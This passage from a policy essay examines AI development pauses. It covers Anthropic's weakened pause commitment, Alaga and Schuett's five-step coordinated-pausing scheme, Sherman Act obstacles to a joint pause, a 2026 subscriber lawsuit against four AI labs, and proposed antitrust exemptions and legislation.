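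The 14 days are almost no help to late organizers, because outsiders may not know when they begin. A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days could help more if developers had to announce its start and an agency could extend it. People outside the company would then know when the wait began and could try to persuade the agency to lengthen it.

### When the author can cancel the wait

Anthropic can end its experiment at any time. In February 2026, it dropped its commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and no regulator or contract prevented it from doing so.

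By June Anthropic had made its commitment more conditional, saying it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In the November essay Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. The commitment now depends on what the company's leaders believe rather than on the state of its safeguards, which an outsider might have been able to check.

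Anthropic has a reasonable argument for the change. It said in June that pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the public deliberation that is missing. But that argument applies to any promise a company makes by itself. Such a promise is hardest to keep when a rival is close behind, and the company that made it also decides whether to keep it.

Voluntary waits still have some value. Journalists and staff can hold a company to a date it has announced, and Anthropic now has outside evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees and could notice if training began early. Keeping the promise may also cost companies less than they fear. Anthropic's shares rose almost 16% on the day Amodei announced the delay, although the rise may have had other causes.

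Governments also cancel waiting periods, so a waiting period is binding only if someone other than whoever set it can enforce it. Trump dropped the 90-day review on the day he was supposed to sign it, and he or a successor could rewrite the 30-day version just as quickly.

### Coordinated pausing and the antitrust problem

One way to get an outside enforcer is for developers to bind one another. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme with five steps:

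1. Developers or outside auditors test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software flaws or helping to design biological weapons.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, along with similar models.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. The first developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
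5. Work resumes only when the model meets a safety threshold.

Such a pause lasts until the developer has fixed the problem, rather than for a set period. Alaga and Schuett left the thresholds open and admitted that defining failure was one of the hardest parts. They described four ways to run the scheme: public pressure alone, a contract among developers, a single auditor that contracts with each developer, or a law. They liked public pressure least and thought the single auditor was the most promising compromise between what would work and what companies might accept. They also worried that a contract policed by the companies would give the public little assurance.

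Competition law is the main obstacle to a joint pause by AI labs. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. American courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they normally condemn an agreement to limit output without considering the reasons for it. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that a joint pause closely resembles an agreement to limit output.

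The antitrust risk depends on how the pause is arranged. A company that pauses by itself is fairly safe because it has made no agreement. A contract among developers carries the most risk, and a shared auditor falls in between, because one company's failed test would still stop another company's product. The terms that would make a pause credible, such as notification, verification and penalties, are also the evidence a plaintiff would need. Safety may not be a defence, since the Supreme Court has rejected an engineering association's argument that price competition would endanger the public.

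In 2023, an open letter asked developers to stop their largest training runs for six months, and none did. On June 4, 2026, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On September 12, Amodei (2026) urged the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to slow the growth of its models' capabilities, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

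Six days later four subscribers sued the companies, alleging an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, points out that they do not object to each company slowing down by itself. The subscribers cite a July statement by AI company employees, apparently the staff petition on pacing, as evidence that the coordination began earlier. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, they also quote Amodei's remark that coordination would need an antitrust waiver and Sam Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one. The lawsuit does not settle what the law allows, but it shows that an essay and a few replies can be enough to get companies sued.

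AI companies then asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. The administration called the request "moat-digging", according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it a ruse. Their suspicion is reasonable, because the companies asking to coordinate already know one another and would write the terms, and a broad exemption could protect agreements that have little to do with safety. Felstead wants developers to be able to pause together, but also opposes a general exemption and asks for a narrow one.

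In July 2026, members of both parties in Congress introduced a much smaller measure, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, to settle how antitrust law applies to companies that share information about their models' risks. Judging by that purpose, it would help with the notification in Alaga and Schuett's third step but not with the pause. A developer could warn its rivals that a model had failed a test, but the companies would still be taking a legal risk if they all agreed to pause.

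A law that required the pause would mostly remove that risk, since companies that obey the same statute are not conspiring. The companies would also no longer decide whether to cancel, and people outside them would have a public text to argue over before the next emergency. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution, but saw no sign in June that Congress was about to adopt it.
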